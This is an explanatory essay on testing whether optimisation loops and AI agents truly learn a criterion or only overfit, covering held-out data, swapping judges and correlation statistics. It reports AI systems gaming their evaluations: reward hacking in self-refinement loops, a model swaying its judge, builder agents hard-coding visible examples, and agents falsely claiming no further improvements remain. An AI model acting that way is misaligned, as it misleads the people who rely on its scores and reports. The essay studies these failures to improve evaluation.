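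The submitted prompt scored 6.19 on the new topics and closed 91% of the gap between B and R. If B was close to the 3.3 of the generic request, R was about 6.5. The last seven training batches averaged 6.29, so the score was only 0.10 lower on new topics. Reporting the best single batch, which scored 6.67, would have overstated the result by about half a point. This is one run chosen as an illustration, so it shows what an agent can do but not how well agents usually do.

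This is stronger evidence of learning than a rising score in a loop. A music run could reach 100 by finding one good melody and keeping it. Here the agent submits a general instruction, and the score is an average over poems on topics that weren't used to tune that instruction, so one lucky poem barely raises it. The prompt is also Haiku 4.5's only source of information about the run, so the agent must have put the useful information into words. Haiku 4.5 is much like the fresh reader of a description, except that it writes instead of judging.

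A good prompt can still come from trial and error. An agent that made random changes and kept those that scored well in large batches would also end up with a prompt that works on new topics, and it would do better with a larger budget. Asking the agent which of two unseen poems the judge will prefer, and why, would help show whether it has a correct idea of the rubric. The submitted prompt may also cover only the features worth the most points and include several instructions that make no difference.

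The baseline, B, also leaves out the optimiser's own ideas about good poetry, because it measures only what Haiku 4.5 writes without guidance. When Opus 4.6 is the optimiser, it may share the judge's taste. The prompt each optimiser writes before seeing any scores would be a better baseline. The omission probably matters little for GPT-5.5, because its early prompts scored slightly below B.

The judge, Opus 4.6, also stays the same throughout, so any quirk in how it reads the rubric raises both the training and final scores. According to a post relayed by Backlist, a site that collects links, one model tried to sway the judge instead of satisfying it.

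A low final score is also hard to interpret because agents tend to stop early. The Milton run used only 478 of its 1,000 labels. In later experiments, Girit's group told the optimiser that a nearly perfect prompt existed and roughly what it would score, but not what the rubric rewarded. With 1,000 labels, this raised GPT-5.5's normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412. The group also replaced the agent with a fresh one at every submission, passing on the best prompt, a summary and all the scored poems. Combined with the hint about the nearly perfect prompt, this roughly doubled Opus 4.6's score at every budget.

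Repeatedly ordering the agent to work harder was less useful. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent claimed to have run out of improvements, and these runs had on average more than half of their labels left. A tester who tried only the plain instructions would have underestimated what these models could learn about the judge.

A prompt may also contain material specific to particular inputs. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved the prompt of an agent that researches questions and cites its sources, then tested it on tasks about other topics. The best prompt included answers to training questions. On 100 held-out tasks, the mean reward was 0.684 with the original prompt and 0.767 with the best one. A version without the memorised answers scored 0.731, so general instructions account for about 57% of the gain. The rest of the gain is odd, because answers about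 one topic shouldn't help with another. The memorised answers may have served as examples of good work, or the difference may be due to chance.

In the same experiments, with only two runs of each kind, feedback that scored each aspect of quality separately produced prompts that transferred, while a single overall score led to a negative result on held-out tasks. Girit and colleagues' optimisers learned transferable prompts from single scores, but they could compare hundreds of scored poems.

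### The same work before another judge

A tester can change only the judge by having a new one score saved outputs from before and after optimisation, then checking whether the gain remains. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used saved outputs to compare two methods of improving prompts for question answering. Llama 3.3, the judge that had guided the search, gave ten prompts from the new method an average score of 4.68 and ten from a rival method 4.50. Judges from other model families scored the same answers and also put the new method ahead. Because the answers were fixed, random variation in writing them couldn't affect the comparison.

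The size of a gain is harder to compare, because judges differ in strictness. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) optimised prompts for legal questions with either a lenient or a strict judge and then switched judges. The optimised prompts still beat the baseline prompt for all four models after the switch. Gains were larger when prompts moved from the lenient judge to the strict one. For Qwen3-235B, the gain was 12.06 points, compared with 5.77 in the other direction. For gpt-oss-120b, the model in the music experiment, the gains were much closer, at 3.92 and 3.21.

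Lenient feedback may produce better prompts, or the strict judge's scores may have had more room to rise. The gain of 12.06 points suggests the second explanation, because no prompt gained more than 6.74 points when the same judge guided and tested it. Dividing each gain by what a prompt with the true criterion would achieve, as the normalised poetry score does, would make the numbers easier to compare.

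Changing the judge can also show that the work hasn't improved at all. In reward hacking, a system raises its score without improving what the score should measure. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in a loop that rewrote 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10, then the author revised it. Both roles had the same written rubric, so the author had no hidden criterion to infer.

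The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds. The four combinations produced 92 chains of essays per model. A second copy of the judge then scored each essay without seeing any earlier rounds, as did three people from a team of 23 with backgrounds in the humanities. No person saw two essays from the same chain.

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop agreed with people about the original essays but gave the revised ones much higher scores than people did. By the last round, the human scores were falling while the judge's stayed high. The copy outside the loop stayed close to the human scores. The gap between the human scores and the inside judge's was larger when author and judge shared three earlier rounds than when they shared one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though it may not have been zero. Grammar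 and punctuation improved steadily by both the human scores and the judge's.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the outside copy was also the same model and its scores didn't inflate. Something in the shared conversation must have mattered. A tester can therefore learn a good deal by giving the final work to a fresh copy of the same judge, which takes almost no extra effort.

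The problem was milder with GPT-4, for which human scores rose in the later rounds, and both models are now very old. But more recent work has found similar gaps. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues found that answers tuned to an LLM judge got higher scores from it, while expert annotators' ratings of tuned and untuned answers differed by only 0.02. The judge seemed to reward structure and presentation.

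Researchers at Scale Labs trained models on medical and scientific questions with rewards from a rubric, then had three strong judges from other model families assess the answers. When the training judge was weak, its scores rose a lot but the panel's did not. The researchers distinguish between a judge that gives credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet and a rubric that leaves out something important. If the rubric is at fault, even strong judges that follow it will prefer answers that judges without it rate as worse. Replacing the judge but keeping the rubric can't detect this fault, so one of the new judges should work without the rubric.

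Both projects trained a model, whereas Pan's author model had fixed weights. Training can exploit a judge's weaknesses much more, so the failures it produces may be more severe than those in a loop of twenty rounds.

A new judge may also share the old one's weakness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems and rewarded it for those it judged correct. In one run, the share of answers that passed rose from 65.2% to 81.3%, while the share that matched the known solution went from 24.2% to 23.4%. A judge from another model family, Qwen, also accepted more of the wrong answers, with the share rising from 34.5% to 61.7%. Scores inflated in only three of the five runs. They did not inflate when the reward came from a checker that solved each problem before comparing answers.

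Unlike mathematics, taste has no known solutions to check against. A second mood classifier or an LLM would be an unsafe final judge for the "sad" music rater, because it could have learned the same associations from similar recordings. People who hear the pieces without knowing the rater's scores would be a better choice, even though they would agree with one another less.

A tester can also reject a real improvement because the second judge is poor. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) developed rubrics meant to separate expert writing from a model's writing. Stronger judges favoured the human stories, but Qwen3.5-27B put the model's stories ahead by 0.55 points. When two judges were strong enough, rubrics developed for one also worked for the other. Before using a new judge, a tester should therefore check that it can tell good work from bad on examples where the answer is clear.

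The prompts for the research agent passed a fairly careful version of this test. One of the researchers labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judge's decisions. Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another model family, agreed with those labels on 91.1% of decisions about relevance and 80.0% of decisions about factual support, at least as well as the original judge did. On 12 held-out tasks, the gain was 0.129 when scored by Opus and 0.069 when scored by the original judge. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the true gain was larger than 0.069, but the gain probably didn't come from the original judge's biases.

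### From one exam question to another

A model that fails to transfer to a different task may still have learned the original criterion. A teacher who knows what makes a good answer about photosynthesis may have little idea how to mark an essay on a poem. A method for finding or applying criteria can transfer between such tasks even when the criteria differ.

*Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* tried to produce rules for writing rubrics that would transfer between exam questions. GPT-5.4 Thinking studied a smaller model's marking errors and revised the rules. Its instructions forbade any mention of the exam question's subject. On other questions, the revised rules usually beat the unrevised ones, but they rarely matched rules learned on the question itself. The median improvement over the unrevised rules was 11% to 18%, depending on how detailed the unrevised rules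 were.

The unimproved starting rules are an easy baseline to beat. Across ten questions and three sets of starting rules, they led to worse marking than no rubric in 19 of 30 cases. On question 9, for instance, agreement with human markers was 0.591 without a rubric and 0.292 with the simplest starting rules, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Transferred rules could have raised 0.292 by half and still led to worse marking than no rubric. A fairer count would include only transfers that also beat marking without a rubric.

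A rule that works well on one task can be wrong for another, as happened with question 4. Markers had to judge how critical a student's stance was, which is a matter of degree, but two of the three sets of starting rules required the model to list key elements and count them. With one of these sets, optimisation reduced the number of answers given an undeserved mark from 51 to 9, but raised the number denied a deserved mark from 11 to 82. Counting works well when a question has a list of expected points. A model that had learned to count more strictly on such questions would probably do badly on question 4 for the same reason.

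### Agents that worked on their two examples

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, ran a test that falls between new inputs and a new task. A coding agent, the builder, must deliver another agent that meets a written requirement. In ten tasks the builder starts from nothing, in ten it adds functions to an existing product, and in five it tries to raise a working agent's score on a benchmark. In the building and editing tasks, the builder can try its work on two example cases. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on six unseen cases, some of which depend on parts of the requirement that the examples leave out.

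Eleven of the 50 agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on their examples but averaged only 9.9 on the unseen cases. The other 39 averaged about 11.6 on those cases, so a high score on the examples didn't indicate a better agent. The builders had the full requirement in writing, so this can't be a failure to infer a hidden criterion. They seem to have treated the examples as the target and neglected the text.

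The 9.9 also reflects both invalid runs and low scores on valid ones. Of 270 recorded runs on unseen cases, 157 (58%) were invalid and scored zero. Nearly all of these stopped with an error or ran out of time, and only 15 runs reached the ten-minute limit, so most must have crashed. If the recorded runs are typical, the valid 42% averaged about 27 points (11.2 / 0.419, where 11.2 is the mean for all 50 agents). Crashes therefore lowered the scores a great deal, but valid runs still met only about a quarter of the rubric requirements.

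Overfitting, which means fitting the known examples so closely that new cases fail, can cause a program to crash. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes a database agent whose 2,073 lines of code recognised phrases from its two examples. The agent ended development with a score of 96, but five of its six unseen runs stopped almost at once because the program didn't recognise the type of request, and the sixth tried to use a table that didn't exist. All six count as invalid runs, although overfitting caused them to fail.

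To separate these cases, the tester could rerun the frozen agent on its original examples in the environment used for the unseen cases. If it crashes there too, it is unreliable or depends on something in the builder's workspace. If it crashes only on the new cases, it has probably overfitted. Reading the code is a poor substitute for this check. With the weakest builder excluded, an LLM reviewer's ratings averaged 44.2 for the code of agents that scored zero and 45.8 for the code of the others.

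The five tasks that start from a working agent measure overfitting more cleanly, because the known and unseen cases come from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the known cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. On PinchBench, a set of agent tasks, a builder based on DeepSeek V4 Pro added instructions, selected by keyword, for the kinds of task it could see. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the known cases and fell by 15.1 on the unseen ones.

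Selection may explain some of the average shortfall, because the procedure kept whichever version scored best on the known cases, and the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. But Wang and colleagues also found code fitted to the known cases in 14 of these 25 runs, and in 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered anything. More direct feedback often didn't help. In eight of ten editing runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the feedback pointed out a violated requirement, but the finished agent still violated it on unseen cases.

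The builders did learn something useful from examples, though. In a separate experiment with three builds per condition, agents that translated scientific PDFs averaged 0 on unseen cases when the builder had no examples and 34.3 when it had two. For agents that turned documents into slides, the averages were 4.2 and 33.5. With four examples, the averages were 33.2 for translation and 15.2 for slides. Results varied so much between builds that the drop for slides might not recur, but two more examples of the same kind weren't enough to prevent overfitting.

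### How repeated use spoils a held-out set

Held-out items stay informative only while nobody uses their results to make choices. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a prompt that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and tries each on the same 100 held-out items. The standard error of each result is about 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 results will be about 1.87 standard errors too high, so the tester will report about 69%. The model never saw the held-out items, but they became part of the optimisation when the tester used them to choose a prompt.

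The music predictions would be even easier to spoil. With only 30 songs, the best of 20 rules unrelated to the rater's preferences would order about 62% of pairs correctly, slightly above the highest figure in Hidaka and colleagues' results. A researcher who kept adjusting the prediction prompt until accuracy looked good could reach that level even if the model had learned nothing about those preferences.

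*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) contains a real example of tuning on too few cases. Researchers adjusted an LLM judge until it agreed with human labels on 12 of a subset of 15 cases (80%). On the full set of 54, it agreed on 28 (51.9%). That figure overstates its agreement on new cases, because the full set includes the 15 used for tuning. Without them, the judge agreed on 16 of 39, or 41%.

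The usual remedy is to divide the data into three parts. For the exam questions, the procedure used 65% of the student answers to suggest changes to the rules, 15% to decide whether to accept each change, and 20% to measure the final result. Scores on the 15% become less reliable as more changes are accepted based on them, so the final measurement needs separate data. The procedure also stopped after three rejected changes in a row, and most runs ended within three to seven rounds, which left little opportunity to select results that were good by chance.

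To guard against later adjustments, AgentSWE records the finished agent and its software environment before the unseen cases run, and checks afterwards that neither has changed. A tester of the music loop could do the same with the model version, the prompt and the history, and decide in advance which comparison counts.

Girit's group tried many ways of encouraging its agents and compared their final scores on the same five judges. The agents never saw the held-out topics, but the researchers learned which methods suited those judges. Choosing the best method this way probably explains only a small part of the improvement, since that method helped with all five judges and the encouragement also worked for GPT-5.5. Still, testing on a few new rubrics written after the group had chosen its method would give a more trustworthy estimate.

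If a tester has to look at held-out results several times, it is safer to reveal only whether each version passed a fixed threshold. Ten pass-or-fail results carry at most ten bits of information, far less than ten detailed lists of errors. Replacing the items is better still, and simulated raters make this easy because a program can score a new set of songs in moments.

Publishing a test set also spoils it eventually. Wang and colleagues released their unseen cases with the rest of the benchmark, so other researchers can check the results. But the developers of later models may train on those cases, deliberately or by accident, and would then need new cases to measure transfer.

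## Comparing success in the loop with success outside it

Hidaka and colleagues ran the music loop 30 times for each rater, and some runs improved far more than others. If scores rose because the model was learning the criterion, the runs that improved most should also do best on unseen songs. A tester can check this by correlating success in the loop with success outside it. Copying or an easy starting song could also produce a positive correlation, so finding one wouldn't prove that the model had learned the criterion. But if a large enough experiment found no correlation, a high score in the loop would be no reason to trust one run's description or history over another's.

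### One rater at a time

Each run provides two numbers, such as its final adaptation ratio A and its accuracy P on held-out songs. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(A − Ā)(P − P̄) / √[Σ(A − Ā)² × Σ(P − P̄)²],

where Ā and P̄ are the averages over one rater's runs. Spearman's version uses ranks instead of values, which limits the influence of a single extreme run.

The tester should calculate r separately for each rater, because pooling can create a correlation that is absent from each rater's own runs. Suppose rater A's runs average an adaptation ratio of 80 and an accuracy of 60%, while rater B's average 30 and 50%. Within each rater's runs, the two measures are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 3 points. Pooling equal numbers of runs gives a correlation of about 0.80, which comes entirely from the difference between the raters. Pooling can also hide a correlation. If r is instead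 0.5 for each rater, but B's average ratio is 20 points lower than A's and its average accuracy 3 points higher, the pooled correlation is zero.

Results from prompt optimisation suggest that this problem arises in practice. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller OpenAI models, kept the revision that did best on validation questions, and tested it on unseen ones. Nine of the 12 revised prompts that improved validation scores also improved test scores. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the published validation and test gains correlate at 0.56. But the model with the larger validation gain also had the larger test gain on only two of the four benchmarks that both models attempted. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions, GPT-4o-mini gained 15.8 points in validation and 4.8 on the test, while GPT-4.1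 Mini gained 14.3 and 23.8.

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, trained a model on different selections of mathematics problems and found almost no relation between reward in training and accuracy on other benchmarks (the correlation was −0.18 across runs and 0.03 across the averages of seven training conditions). They conclude that nobody should choose training problems by the reward they produce. That may be right, but each condition's reward also depends on how hard its problems are. Hard problems can lower the reward and still teach the model a lot, so these correlations don't show whether runs with higher reward on the same problems transfer better. Each condition had only three to five runs, too few to test this.

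A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gains. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested GEPA, a program that repeatedly revises a prompt and keeps the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation questions, scores on three tasks rose by 38.8, 18.8 and 6.2 points, while accuracy on 600 held-out questions changed by 19.2, 1.2 and −0.9 points. The correlation across the three tasks is 0.96, even though only 1.2 points of the 18.8-point gain carried over.

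### What 30 runs per rater can show

For the five raters in the prediction task, Hidaka and colleagues correlated the final adaptation ratio with accuracy when the model had both the description and the history. The table adds approximate 95% intervals for Pearson's r.

| Rater | Pearson's r | 95% interval | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2–B2 range | −0.267 | −0.57 to 0.10 | −0.240 |
| Falling contour | 0.126 | −0.25 to 0.47 | 0.115 |
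| 60-second duration | 0.207 | −0.17 to 0.53 | 0.216 |
| Sad | 0.260 | −0.11 to 0.57 | 0.313 |
| Rising contour and 150 BPM | −0.276 | −0.58 to 0.09 | −0.185 |

The intervals use Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3).

For the sad rater, r = 0.26 gives z = 0.266. With 30 runs the standard error is 0.192, so the interval for z runs from −0.111 to 0.643. Converting back to r gives −0.11 to 0.57, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. Smaller experiments give even wider intervals. *InferenceEvolve*, a 2026 study of programs that estimate causal effects, reports a correlation of 0.77 between search scores and true performance on one dataset, but from only four runs, so the interval is −0.74 to 0.99. With three runs, as on another of its datasets, Fisher's formula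 gives no interval because it divides by zero.

None of the five music correlations was significant after Holm's correction, which makes the threshold stricter when there are several tests. With five tests, the smallest p-value must fall below 0.05/5, or 0.01. For 30 runs, that requires a correlation of at least about 0.46 in either direction. A true correlation of 0.3 would be detected only about one time in six, and even one of 0.58 would be missed one time in five. A non-significant result for any one rater is therefore weak evidence of no relation. The correction is only part of the reason, because even a single uncorrected test would have required a correlation of about 0.36.

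The five results are more informative together. Averaging their z values, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does to pool correlations, gives an overall r of about 0.01, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.18. This method treats the raters as independent, although they share the same 30 starting songs. Positive correlations for some raters might also cancel out negative ones for others. However, the five values differ by about as much as chance could plausibly produce (p ≈ 0.10), so there is little reason to interpret their signs. The two negative values belong to the only raters for which the loop beat diverse generation, but this may be a coincidence.

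Even a correlation of 0.18 would be of little practical use. If both measures had normal distributions, the run with the higher adaptation ratio would be the better predictor in only about 56% of pairs of runs. On this evidence, a run's high score isn't a good reason to choose its description or history. But the data don't show that learning was unrelated to success in the loop, because accuracy on 30 songs is a poor measure of learning.

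### What could hide a real relation

Random error pulls correlations towards zero. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

observed r ≈ true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of P).

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as an observed correlation of about 0.24. The upper limit of 0.18 for the five raters together would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.37.

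Hidaka and colleagues ran each combination of song and rater only once, so nobody can calculate the reliability of their adaptation ratios. For accuracy, coin flips would give a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which is a rough estimate of the variation due to chance. The standard deviation between runs was 2.9 points for the 60-second duration, so real differences would have a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points, and the reliability would be about 0.32. For the falling contour, the standard deviation between runs was 7.3 points, and the same calculation gives a reliability of 0.89.

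Even if reliability were high, the runs might not differ in how well they had learned the criterion. Their histories might have led the model to use different irrelevant features, such as the number of bars, that happen to match the rater's preferences on these 30 songs. A tester could use the existing data to check for this by splitting the songs into two groups of 15, with 105 pairs each, and seeing whether the runs that did well on one group also did well on the other.

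A more basic problem is that near-chance accuracy can hide what a run learned. If the model can't read the relevant feature from a score, a run that found the right rule will predict no better than one that learned nothing, and the correlation will be close to zero however much the runs differ in what they learned. This is another reason to include a positive control.

A correlation also shrinks when most runs end near the maximum. If u is the remaining spread of adaptation ratios divided by their original spread, a correlation of r becomes

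r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Halving the spread of scores reduces a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.35. If all the scores are the same, no correlation can be computed. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), for example, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 100% on both the validation and held-out tasks in all three runs. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which tests whether models can predict their own behaviour, leaves out nine cases in which the behaviour never occurred and marks those with low reliability. Scores close to the maximum were probably a smaller problem in the music experiment, where the average adaptation ratio over all raters was only 52, but a scatter plot for each rater would show whether this is so.

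When the rater is an exact formula, scoring errors don't distort the adaptation ratio. With noisy raters or small validation sets, some runs look successful because of lucky scores. Hu and Tang measured this in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. With 16 validation questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions, depending on the task and model. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* reports a smaller gain on 500 held-out tasks than on the 24 validation tasks, and attributes this to having so few validation tasks and a noisy judge, which made it easy to choose a lucky prompt.

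### What could create a false relation

Hidaka and colleagues also correlated the adaptation ratio with the average score of newly written pieces. Only one correlation remained significant after correction, at r = 0.617 (confidence interval about 0.33 to 0.80) for the C2–B2 range when the model had the history without the description. Its p-value of about 0.0003 remains significant even after correcting for all 20 combinations of five raters and four informed contexts, although the largest of 20 noisy correlations is usually an overestimate.

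Copying could explain this result, because a successful run for the C2–B2 rater fills its history with lower notes for the model to imitate. The other positive tendencies were not significant, but Hidaka and colleagues found that they also occurred mainly when the context included the history. They were nearly absent with ranked examples, which came from the same starting songs but not from the loop, so the starting songs alone are less likely to have produced them.

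For a given rater, songs that began one standard deviation further from full marks ended with adaptation ratios 6.4 points higher. A song that starts far from full marks leaves room for large changes in the feature the rater likes, which may also make the preference easier to spot in the history. The run would then score well on both measures because of its starting song, even if progress in the loop contributed nothing to its predictions.

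Shared errors have a similar effect. In *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026), two measures of how hard an image was to classify had errors with a correlation of 0.28 when both came from the same training run, so they would have agreed more than they should. The same could happen in a loop with a human rater if one person scored both the loop's output and the new pieces on the same day, because a generous mood would raise both scores. Having different people score them, or the same person on different days, would reduce the problem.

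Analysts can also create a correlation by choosing which results to keep. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) compares gains in the score that guided optimisation with gains in accuracy on 12 tasks. The correlation was significant for the Llama and Gemma models, but for Qwen it was significant only after two tasks were removed. There may be good reasons to treat those tasks separately, but removing the worst-fitting points nearly always strengthens a correlation. A combined test that kept every task is better evidence, and it was still significant (p = 0.03).

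### A design that could settle the question

Before running anything, the tester should decide how large a correlation would matter. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 runs for one rater at the usual 0.05 threshold, or 125 at the 0.01 threshold that applies to the smallest of five p-values. When each trial takes little compute, the tester can run many more. *GFlowPO* (2026) samples 1,000 prompts and correlates training accuracy with test accuracy separately for each of six tasks. With 1,000 independent trials, the confidence interval around a small correlation extends only about 0.06 on either side.

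Music runs take longer, but four runs from each of the 30 starting songs would give 120 runs per rater, or 600 for five raters, compared with 480 in the original experiment. Testing predictions in one context would take 522,000 judgements, about as many as Hidaka and colleagues used for all their contexts.

The repeated runs would show how much of the variation comes from the song and how much from chance events within a run. If one run from a given song has reliability ρ, the average of K runs has reliability

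Kρ / [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.4, averaging four runs raises reliability to about 0.73. Averages are useful for comparing songs, but to find out whether a better run transfers better, the tester has to compare individual runs from the same song. A multilevel model (another name for a mixed-effects model) can do both:

P = a + b × (A − Ā_song) + c × (Ā_song − Ā_rater) + song effect + error.

Here Ā_song is the average adaptation ratio over the four runs with the same song and rater, Ā_rater is the average over all that rater's runs, and a has a separate value for each rater. If b is positive, runs that improved more than others with the same song and rater also predicted preferences better. An easy starting song can't explain this, because all four runs share it, but it can affect c, which compares different songs. The existing data have only one run for each song and rater, so they can't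 separate b from c.

The tester should let b vary between raters, although five raters are too few to estimate that variation well. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) analyses similarly grouped data, with 119 results from 15 models on eight tasks. Its regression gives each task its own baseline and allows for similarities between results from the same model.

More runs won't help much if the measurements stay poor. The test needs more than 30 held-out songs and accurate scores from the rater. Hu and Tang found that checking the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error was still about as large as a typical gain, so 64 questions would be too few to rank runs by improvement.

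Correcting the final correlation by dividing it by √(reliability of A × reliability of P) is risky when either reliability is close to zero. Li and Ni applied this correction to two measures of difficulty within each of 100 classes of images, and in 70 classes it gave impossible correlations, greater than 1 or less than −1. They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper limits of their intervals, which keeps the correction small. In simulations with 500 items, this method more than halved the average squared error, but with 30 runs per rater it might often leave the correlation uncorrected.
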